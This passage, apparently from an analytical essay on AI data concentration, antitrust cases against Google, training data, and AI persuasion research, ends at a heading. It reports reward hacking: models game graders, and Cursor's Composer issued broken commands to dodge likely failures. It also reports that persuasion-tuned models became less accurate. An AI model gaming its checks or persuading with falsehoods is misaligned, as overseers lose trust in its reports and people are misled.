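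In June 2026, after the case opened, Google let publishers worldwide opt out of its AI search features without affecting their ordinary ranking, on the same day the UK ordered it to offer such a choice. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire in July asking whether they would use the opt-out. A publisher that stays in lets Google write answers that may replace a visit to its site. If it leaves, its ordinary links keep their rank but appear below answers that draw on its competitors. No single publisher can stop Google from answering a user's question, so each may rationally stay in even if all would be better off leaving together.

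In August 2026 a French press trade association asked the Autorité to make Google pay for the content in its AI answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*. In October five other French groups complained to the Commission that publishers depend on Google's search engine but have no effective control over the use of their work. They promised evidence collected since AI Overviews and AI Mode launched in France in July, but their public statement contains no figures for lost traffic, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. The Commission can impose binding changes on Google or fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

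Turkey has gone furthest in practice. On 8 October 2026 its Competition Board ordered interim measures against Google while its investigation continues. Google must treat news publishers without discrimination, agree terms that reflect the economic value of their content, and let them control its use in AI features without losing visibility elsewhere in search. According to Antitrust Intelligence's *Turkish Regulatory Pressure Mounts Over Google’s AI Features* (2026), the Board acted on strong initial indications of abuse, a lower standard than a final finding.

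The order may be difficult to apply. Rijo (2026) points out in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* that it sets no deadline and specifies no technical method. It also doesn't specify how to calculate the economic value of an article. The preliminary inquiry covered lost traffic, unfair contracts, unequal treatment of publishers and whether Google's AI features shut out competing chatbots. The interim measures protect publishers but don't directly help competing chatbots.

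Traffic will be important evidence in both Google cases, since publishers say that AI answers take away their readers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish watchdog opens probe into Google's AI-generated summaries* cites a Reuters Institute survey in which media executives expected visits from search engines to fall by 43 percent over three years. Those executives have a stake in the outcome. The authorities can ask Google for its records of who clicked on what, while publishers can see only the visits that reach their own sites.

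### When data makes a firm compete harder

These cases tend to treat a firm's data as a source of harm, but data can also lead a firm to offer its customers a better deal. The economists Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor worked out how to tell the difference in *Data and Competition* (2020). They describe each firm as choosing how good a deal to offer, whatever combination of price, quality and advertising it uses to do so. Call the value of that deal to a customer u, and the amount of data the firm holds δ. The firm's profit is

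r(u, δ) × D(u)

where r is the profit it makes on each customer and D is the number of customers it attracts, given what its rivals offer. A better deal attracts more customers but usually earns less from each. More data makes the firm want to offer a better deal when

∂² ln r / ∂u ∂δ > 0

Data makes a firm compete harder if it reduces the *percentage* of profit per customer that the firm loses by offering customers a slightly better deal, and less hard if it raises that percentage. De Cornière and Taylor call data pro-competitive in the first case and anti-competitive in the second. The test does not include the demand function, so an authority can often apply it without estimating demand.

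Suppose an AI subscription is worth $30 a month to each user, costs $10 to provide and sells for $20. The user gains $10 and the firm earns $10, so a $1 price cut would reduce the firm's profit per user by 10 percent. Now suppose usage data improves the product until it is worth $35. The firm could charge $25, leave users as well off as before, and earn $15. A $1 price cut would then reduce its profit per user by less than 7 percent. The firm would gain more from each extra customer, so it would compete harder for them.

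Data that reveals how much each customer is willing to pay can have the opposite effect. Suppose a customer would pay nearly $10 for the first hour of a service, steadily less for each further hour, and nothing after ten hours. If the service costs nothing to provide and the firm charges $5 an hour, the customer buys five hours, the firm earns $25, and the customer gets $12.50 of value beyond what they pay. If the firm cuts the price to $4, the customer buys six hours, the firm's profit falls by $1, or 4 percent, and the customer's gain rises to $18.

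A firm that knew how much the customer valued each hour could charge for each one separately and sell all ten, which are worth $50 in total. If it left the customer with $12.50, it would keep $37.50. Raising the customer's gain to $18 would now cost the firm $5.50, nearly 15 percent of its profit. Because generosity now costs the firm more, it leaves the customer with less.

Data for selling advertisements falls between the two. If a service costs nothing to run and better targeting raises the value of every advertisement by a fifth, removing one advertisement from a page costs the same percentage of profit as before, so the data has no effect on how hard the firm competes. AI answers, however, cost money to generate. If a chatbot shows each user 10 advertisements worth 1 cent each and spends 4 cents on computing, removing one advertisement costs its developer 1 cent of 6 cents of profit,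 about 17 percent. If targeting makes each advertisement worth 1.2 cents, the loss is 1.2 cents out of 8, or 15 percent, so the developer becomes a little more willing to show fewer.

For the theories of harm, how a firm uses data therefore matters more than how much it has. Training a better model on usage data looks pro-competitive on this test, but it also feeds the data feedback loop. The calculation covers only a firm's choice at one moment, whereas in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model the harm comes later, once the smaller rival has given up.

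De Cornière has warned authorities against arguing exclusion and exploitation together, and the framework helps explain why. If data leads a firm to offer its customers a better deal, rivals lose business and some may leave the market, but customers gain, at least at first. If data leads it to offer a worse deal, customers lose and rivals can win them more easily. An authority that accuses a firm of both, over the same customers and the same use of data, is probably contradicting itself unless it argues that one harm follows the other. The same reasoning applies to data acquired in a merger, so rivals may complain most about the mergers that benefit customers most in the short run.

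The Google cases partly avoid this problem because the alleged victims are different groups. Publishers and video creators supply Google with content, while rival developers compete with it. Google could underpay its suppliers and also stop its rivals from using the same material, as it allegedly does on YouTube. The link between the two harms is weaker for publishers. A publisher that gets a bad deal from Google can still license the same articles to OpenAI, so Google's unfair terms do not by themselves exclude rivals.

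The two complaints also need different remedies. If the Commission made Google pay publishers and let them refuse, Google would pay more for content, but small developers would still have no easier way to get it. If it made YouTube let other developers train on its videos, rivals would gain, but creators who object to Google using their work would see several more companies use it. To help both groups, the Commission would need to add a payment or consent requirement to that order, and the payments could again keep out the smallest developers.

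## The capability objection

Competition authorities can act only when a firm harms a market. Some critics would object to data accumulation even if every open case ended well and a dozen rivals went on selling cheap chatbots. They worry about capability advantage, because a developer can use a lead in ability without selling anything. Their argument has four steps:

1. The most capable models now depend on scarce data.
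2. Developers get that data by running products with many users or by spending a great deal of money.
3. Models that excel at science, computer security or AI research give their owners power outside any market.
4. If a few developers hold most of the data, they will therefore hold most of the power.

The objection combines two claims made by different writers. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, a working paper from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, argue that control of data and computing power now matters more than talent or clever model designs. Grey and Segerie (2025), in their survey *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list the concentration of power among the dangers of AI and point out that it can happen without any AI system misbehaving. To connect the two claims, a critic has to show that data, and not only chips or money, separates the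 leading developers from the rest.

### The text that was going to run out

The scarcity claim originally concerned public text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), working with the research group Epoch AI, estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read (one token is about 0.8 of an English word). They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 they had forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024.

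"Will We Run Out of Data?" revised its forecast of when training text will run out because researchers had found two ways to make better use of existing text. The original forecast assumed that about half of all good text came from edited sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than those collections, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Models could also be trained on the same text several times without much loss, which raised the effective supply by another factor of two to five.

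The forecast period has begun, but outsiders can't tell how close developers are to the limit. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* says that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training sets for several of their largest models.

Researchers have meanwhile found ways to get more out of existing text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) gave small models a tenth of the text normally recommended for their size. When a model stopped improving, a second model rephrased the same documents or turned them into exercises. Yu and Xiong had trained this second model to write clearly, stay faithful to the original and focus on what the first model had not yet learned. Measured by how much fresh text would have produced the same scores, their method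 got 3.4 to 5.2 times as much out of the documents as simple repetition did.

Their largest model had 2 billion parameters, while Stanford HAI gives 3 trillion for xAI's Grok 4, so the method may work less well at that scale. *BeyondWeb* (2025) also reports that the right kind of synthetic data can carry models past the "data wall", but Stanford HAI sees no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of human text in pre-training. Either way, public text is a weak basis for the capability objection, because the leading developers all draw on much the same supply.

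### Demonstrations, tasks and environments

The objection is stronger for data that developers have to create, including demonstrations written by experts, graded tasks and training environments. A *graded task* is an instruction paired with a way of checking the result, usually a program. A *training environment* is the simulated setting where a model attempts the task, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Developers use both to train *agents*, which are models that carry out multi-step jobs using software tools. They can also learn from records of agents at work, which include each step and whether the user kept the result.

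Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI. In the usual method, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. The model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time. A store of tasks loses value as models improve, so the developer has to keep finding harder ones.

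Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and a faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Finding experts is fairly easy, according to one founder, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Graders also need repeated testing, because models find ways to get a high score without doing the job. For example, a model may look up the fix in a later version of the code.

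Sellers offer tasks either to several developers or exclusively to one, and two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much. That price favours developers with large budgets. Radsch found exclusive licences for archives extremely rare, but exclusive deals for tasks are common enough to have a going rate.

### Learning from users at work

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has published some of the clearest evidence that a developer can improve a model by watching how people use it. The company had more than a million daily users in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One feature, Tab, predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and explain how they trained it on which suggestions users accepted and rejected.

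In a simplified version of their method, the model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing for staying silent. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Multiplying the two changes (0.79 × 1.28) gives about 1.01, so programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but had a fifth fewer to deal with. The model had learned when to keep quiet, which makes the product better but doesn't show that it could write more difficult code.

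Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and releasing an improved model as often as every five hours. In live comparisons, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small and come from the company's own tests, but Cursor can repeat the process several times a day. Jackson and colleagues value live data because simulating a computer is much easier than simulating a user.

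Live training also brought new ways to cheat. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then started counting those examples as failures.

This kind of training works best with reactions to the current model, since reactions to an older version concern choices the new one might not make. A developer with a large archive of old conversations may therefore learn less from it than a rival learns from its current users. That supports the claim that ability depends on running a popular product, but it weakens the case against keeping large stores of data.

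A product also doesn't need a huge audience to provide useful data. Cursor's audience is tiny compared with ChatGPT's, yet its Composer 2.5 model rivalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at coding for a fraction of the price, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor, a mid-sized firm with good usage data, started from Kimi K2.5, a free open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

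### Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that organises people to label data and write examples for AI developers. Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, about double its previous valuation and 33 times its 2024 revenue of $870 million.

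Scale's other customers quickly began to leave. Google, the largest, had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year but was preparing to cut ties, according to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Microsoft was backing away and xAI was looking to leave. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products, and they feared that Meta would learn their research plans. OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence of alarm because, according to Metz (2025) in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, it was already winding down the relationship to get more specialised data, and Scale supplied only a small fraction of its needs.

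The price suggests that Meta valued expert data highly, though part of the money was presumably for hiring Wang. The customers' reaction had more to do with secrecy. A list of the tasks a developer orders reveals what its next model is supposed to do, so the order is sensitive even if the finished examples are ordinary.

The customers also found other suppliers easily. Handshake, a competitor with a network of people with doctorates, said demand tripled overnight. Meta had bought a large stake in one supplier without gaining control of its experts, who could work elsewhere. This is probably the best evidence against the claim that a single firm could corner expert data, although small developers may still struggle to pay any supplier's prices.

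Moving to other suppliers didn't remove the risk of exposure. Mercor, one of the firms OpenAI had turned to, suffered a breach in 2026 that may have revealed how several developers train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

### Is data or computing power the limit?

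If computing power limits developers more than data does, the first step of the argument is doubtful. Cursor is a useful test case because it has plenty of usage data. When it announced in April 2026 that it would train models on xAI's Colossus computing cluster, it said that it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and that each increase in computing power had produced a meaningfully better model. A company announcing a computing deal has an obvious reason to say that. But SpaceX, which controls xAI, later bought Cursor for $60 billion, and The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap* describes the arrangement as an exchange of computing power for coding expertise. Each company got what it lacked, so the scarcer input seems to differ between firms.

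Developers spend more on computing than on data. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year at that rate. A year earlier, it had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to spend more on data than on computing if data became the bottleneck. Judging by these figures, that hasn't happened.

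But an input can be important even when developers spend little on it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, more than most tasks cost. A developer that buys a bad task to save money may also waste that computing. This is how Barber and Denain can call creating tasks a "key bottleneck" while agreeing that computing costs far more.

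Researchers have also tried to measure how much of AI's progress comes from something other than extra computing, by tracking how quickly the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, collects three estimates, which imply that the requirement halves every six to eight months. People usually call this "algorithmic progress", but the figure includes every improvement that extra computing doesn't explain, including better data.

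*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) divides AI progress into computing, algorithms and data, and attributes to data a large fraction of the progress that computing does not explain. Its author argues from experience and describes the case as "theoretically just vibes". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that better data may account for most of this remainder, but adds that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. Data's share is therefore still uncertain.

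Even if data accounts for a large share of capability gains, that would not settle the matter, because a developer can improve its data without having more of it or keeping it from others. For Olmo 3, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI concentrated on removing duplicates and choosing good documents. Stanford HAI calls one Olmo 3 model comparable to Grok 4 on several tests, although Grok 4 is nearly 90 times larger. On a high-school mathematics competition, however, Olmo 3 scored 78.1 percent and Grok 4 scored 92.7 percent. If developers make most of their gains by filtering text that anyone can crawl, exclusive data matters less to the objection than data in general.

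### How ability becomes power

Suppose a developer's model is the first to find a serious flaw in software that most banks use. The developer can warn the banks, tell its government, sell the information or keep it, and it has those choices even if it has no customers. A model that is good at AI research can help build its successor, so the developer may widen its lead without releasing anything. Market shares would reveal neither kind of power. (The ability to persuade people raises a separate problem, about who knows what.)

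Scientific ability turns into power more slowly than ability in security or AI research. A model may propose a promising drug, but somebody still has to make it, test it on patients and convince a regulator to approve it. The people who control those stages can bargain with the model's owner. Security and AI research have fewer such stages because most of the work happens on computers.

Users' data matters more for some of these abilities than for others. Security draws on programming, where graded tasks and usage data have already proved useful. For AI research, developers can create much of the data themselves. Barber and Denain report that companies build some environments in-house partly because their own staff know AI research best. A developer could therefore gain the ability critics fear most without a large public product, and restricting what it collects from users would do little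 to prevent this.

The last step, from concentrated data to concentrated power, also depends on how large a lead must be to matter. According to Stanford HAI, companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42. But universities are short of computing power as well as data, so the counts don't show which shortage held them back.

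Rivals do catch up, as Cursor did in coding, and they can train on a stronger model's outputs. In a consumer market, that may be enough to limit the leader's market power, since customers can switch once a cheaper product is good enough. In security, a lead of a few months can be decisive because an attacker may need to exploit a flaw only once. The capability objection can therefore hold even when rivals catch up fast enough to refute the market-power objection.

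Spreading the ability more widely could create another danger. Grey and Segerie warn that one motivated person with AI might do harm that previously required a team of experts. A critic who worries that three companies have a model that can break into banks shouldn't be reassured if three hundred have one. For such abilities, outside supervision may matter more than how many companies have them.

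### Data as a national asset

Governments apply a similar argument to countries. China's leadership listed data as a factor of production in 2020, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called high-quality data a national strategic asset and warned that other countries had moved ahead in collecting scientific data. Britain has planned a National Data Library to open more public-sector data to researchers and companies.

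Marty and Warin link such policies to a fear of dependence. A country that relies on foreign models could lose access through sanctions, export controls or a change in contract terms, and it imports whatever values the developers built in. They cite a survey that found AI chips in data centres in only 33 countries, 24 of which could train a full-scale model. The survey identified 132 large clusters, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union.

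Those figures count computing sites regardless of size, and they don't measure who holds useful data. Having the equipment also isn't enough to produce notable models. The EU has slightly more clusters than the United States, but Stanford HAI attributes 50 of 2025's notable models to the United States, 30 to China and one to France, the only EU country on its list.

Marty and Warin's main counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that came close to the leaders in early 2025 with much less computing. They think its efficiency reduced the need for large clusters and datasets but did not remove it. DeepSeek's success weakens the idea that only the richest American firms can build strong models. It is less encouraging for most of Africa and South America, where the survey found notable facilities only in South Africa and Brazil.

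A national dataset could still give such a country some bargaining power. A government with good medical records for its whole population might ask a foreign developer for computing time, or a copy of the finished model, in exchange for access to them. But without the equipment to train or run the model at home, it would still depend on the foreign developer after handing over the data.

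## The objection about one-sided knowledge

Even if all AI developers had equally capable models and none dominated a market, the owner of a popular chatbot would still hold the questions of hundreds of millions of people, and nobody outside the company could read them. Critics say this one-sided knowledge gives the owner epistemic leverage, which can take three forms. A developer may learn things about people and companies that they cannot learn about it. It may be the only one able to see how people use AI. It may also shape what people believe, because so many get their answers from it.

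### Knowing without being known

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, calls the imbalance *epistemic inequality*, which she defines as "unequal access to learning" that companies impose through hidden ways of capturing, analysing and controlling information. It appears as a widening gap between what people can know and what others can know about them. Industrial society divided labour, so its politics centred on economic equality. Zuboff expects the politics of digital society to centre on the division of learning: who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides.

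Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, objected that a Google search for his name still led to a notice about the foreclosure of his home, years after he had resolved the matter. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled in his favour and established a "right to be forgotten". Google described the case as a conflict between privacy and the public's right to know. Zuboff thinks the court was deciding who has the right to know about a person's past, the person or Google. On her account, privacy is an effect of controlling the knowledge of one's own life, because people with that control can choose what to disclose.

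Zuboff also explains why companies keep wanting more data. They use some of what a service records to improve it. They use the rest, which Zuboff calls *behavioral surplus*, to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers. More data improves the predictions, but the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it, so competition pushes companies from watching people towards steering them. Zuboff's examples include two Facebook experiments, published in 2012 and 2014, in which the company altered what users saw to test whether more of them would vote and whether their moods would change.

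The theory fits advertising companies better than developers that make their money from subscriptions. A developer that trains on conversations to improve its chatbot is not using surplus in Zuboff's sense, since the data goes back into the service. But conversations reveal more than searches. A search log might show that somebody looked up a drug, while a conversation about the same drug could include the dose, the illness and what the person has not told their doctor. If engineers at four rival carmakers all asked a chatbot about the same battery fault, its developer could also know of an industry-wide problem before any of the carmakers did. Contracts with business customers often limit what a developer may do with their conversations, but the customers cannot inspect the logs to check that it complies.

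Zuboff writes that "unequal knowledge about us produces unequal power over us". The unequal knowledge is hard to dispute, but some of Zuboff's evidence that it produces unequal power comes from companies' own descriptions, including a document in which Facebook told advertisers it could detect when young people felt insecure. A company that sells advertising has reason to exaggerate such abilities.

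### What outsiders can check

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish studies of how people use their chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to the middle of 2025. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI. Software removed personal details from one message in each conversation, and a language model then sorted the messages into categories by following written instructions. No one on the team read any of the messages. Nearly 80 percent of conversations fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing.

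Outsiders can check part of this by repeating the team's test, since the paper prints most of the classifier's instructions and the test conversations are public. But nobody outside OpenAI can draw a second sample from its logs or find out how often the classifier errs on private messages. The United Nations University notes that such classifiers can make mistakes, especially with nuanced or multilingual conversations. The team also left out business customers and users who were not logged in, had opted out of training, or gave their age as under 18.

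These exclusions matter for the uses that worry people most. The team found that only 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, whereas an earlier ranking that one researcher compiled by hand from online posts had put therapy and companionship first. OpenAI's figure is probably much more accurate for adults, since few people post online about everyday uses such as asking a chatbot for a recipe. But it leaves out teenagers, and 1.9 percent of the roughly 18 billion messages ChatGPT received each week in July 2025 would still be some 340 million. OpenAI could study how those conversations went, and everyone else would have to rely on its account.

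Comparing usage across companies is no easier. Chatterji and colleagues report that 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages concern programming, compared with 33 percent of work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They think the gap comes partly from different users and partly from Anthropic counting only conversations that might involve a job. Measuring how much each factor contributes would require both companies' logs.

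A company also chooses which questions to study with its data. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, presents the findings as evidence that the product creates economic value. The logs show what people asked for, which is weaker evidence of what they gained from the answers.

Anthropic has made a little more of its data public. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Anthropic's first usage report covered about a million conversations from a single week, and the company published its data so that outside researchers could review it. The published data consisted of tallies, and the conversations stayed private. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) described sampling conversations every day and linking the results to a survey. Users who handed the most work to Claude thought AI would do more of their job within a year, yet they were also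 the most hopeful about their pay and job security. Very few organisations can connect what so many people do with what they think.

Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a recent pilot in which outside researchers chose the questions. Research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic's system analysed the conversations and returned only aggregate findings. This removes the company's control over what researchers ask, but sceptics still have to trust its system to produce the answers.

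Privacy explains much of this secrecy and is a good reason not to publish the conversations. But it is a weaker reason to keep out an inspector with a legal duty of confidentiality, who could check the published results against a fresh sample.

### Questions that used to be public

Developers also gain knowledge that the public loses. For years, programmers posted their questions on Stack Overflow, a website where other programmers answer them and anyone can read the exchange. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead may get help faster, but the next person with the same problem will not find that exchange on the web. The chatbot's developer keeps the record and can learn from it.

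Posting on Stack Overflow fell after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. To measure ChatGPT's effect, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. They published the comparison in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. If something else had discouraged people from posting, such as a general decline in question-and-answer sites, the other forums should have shrunk in the same way.

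Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to those forums within six months. The researchers consider this a lower bound, since some users of the comparison forums presumably turned to ChatGPT too. The drop was larger for the most popular programming languages. The method would be harder to apply today because chatbots have become good at mathematics.

The study gives little support for the idea that chatbots took only the repetitive questions and left the interesting ones in public. Users' ratings of the remaining posts did not change significantly, and experienced contributors cut back about as much as beginners did.

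Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages concern programming, which would be roughly 110 million messages a day in June 2025. Many of these would never have become forum posts, but the developer of a leading chatbot now sees which errors programmers run into, and which fixes they accept, at a scale that no public site can match. The loss of public posts is hard to prevent because most people who ask a chatbot instead are better off.

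### Does a personal file help to persuade?

A developer that wanted to steer people could use its records about each of them, its model's skill, or its position as the place they go with questions. One company may have all three, but limits on collecting personal data would address only the records.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much personal information helps language models persuade people. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 models that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these people's opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

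Some of the models had information about the person they were talking to. In one version, the model's instructions included the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. In the others, the researchers trained models or scoring systems on such explanations together with nine facts, including age, gender and party. On average, personal information added 0.43 points to the effect, and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle et al. (2025) likewise found that messages tailored to individuals had little more effect than a single generic message.

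Some evidence points the other way. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic messages did, including in how much they were willing to pay. A year of conversations also contains much more information about a person than nine facts.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested something closer to a chatbot's memory. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions, another's received summaries of them, and a third's received a profile drawn from a survey. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did change how people sought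 advice and shared information, so it may help a developer obtain more data even if it doesn't make the chatbot much more convincing.

So far, the link Zuboff draws from knowledge about individuals to power over them looks weak for political opinions. A developer with years of intimate conversations might influence people more than these experiments did, but the experiments give little reason to assume so.

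### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues found larger gains from other changes in their 2025 study. A model told to supply facts and evidence had a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive.

Training models specifically to persuade also made them more persuasive. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to build a system that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points on average for open-weight models. One small model rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The methods that made models more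 persuasive also made them less accurate.

The scoring system learned from accumulated records of which conversations had changed people's minds, and those records would work just as well without names. Ordinary chat logs rarely show what a user believed before and after the conversation. A shopping assistant's logs would come closer, since they could show whether the user bought the product.

Many of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Each person had a text conversation with either an AI model or a human persuader, without learning which. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The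 debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash bonuses.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but that could have been chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from making more claims, about 37 in a conversation compared with 12 under the limits.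 False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were false.

The researchers also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

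Several developers make persuasive models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four developers on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. Rival campaigns could therefore get similar help from AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 study that developers would still have leverage, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. This would be true even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

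The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 study, does not allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because transcripts labeled with their effect on people's opinions could help someone train a persuasive model. A developer that gathered similar records privately would face no such rule.

### Being the place where people ask

A search engine does not need to argue with anyone to influence them, because it decides what they see first. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much this matters. The European Commission had fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for demoting rival price-comparison services in its results while displaying its own prominently, and the size of the effect on traffic was in dispute. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use a measure called *performative power*, the largest average change in people's behaviour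 that a platform could cause by acting differently:

PP = max over a of the average over q of E|z(q, a₀) − z(q, a)|

Here q is a search, a₀ is the platform's usual arrangement of results, and a is any alternative arrangement. The outcome z is 1 if the person clicks a particular result and 0 if not, and E is the expected value.

The researchers built a browser extension and persuaded 85 people to install it. For each search, it randomly left the results alone, swapped some of them, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The extension made its changes in about 40 milliseconds, and early users gave no sign of noticing them. After five months, the researchers had 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

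The top result normally received 43 percent of clicks. It received 24 percent when moved down one place, and lost more than half its clicks when moved down two. On searches where shopping boxes appeared, the boxes, advertisements and a one-place demotion together cut its clicks by 66 percent. The extension tested only modest changes, so these figures are a minimum for the effect Google could have. Google's ranking also reflected real usefulness, because its usual first choice attracted more clicks at the top than other results did when moved there.

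Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical price-comparison site that gets 80 percent of its visitors from Google, 70 percent of them while it ranks in the top two results. If a layout change removes 66 percent of clicks from the first result and about a fifth less than that from the second, a cautious estimate of the average loss is 53 percent. Google could therefore redirect about 30 percent of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

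The participants were acquaintances and contacts of the researchers, so the exact numbers may not hold for everyone. But the experiment clearly separates control over the page from data about users. The extension never stored what people searched for and rearranged results by the same fixed rules for everyone, so control over the page was enough to produce the effect.

However, clicking a link is different from holding a belief, and people choosing between two plausible links may have no opinion for the ranking to overcome. AI answers fall somewhere between ranking and arguing, because a chatbot both chooses the sources and writes the summary. Chatterji and colleagues describe information-seeking on ChatGPT as a very close substitute for web search. If people treat it that way, the developer's choice of sources could redirect attention at least as strongly as a search ranking does, although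 the experiment did not cover AI answers.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

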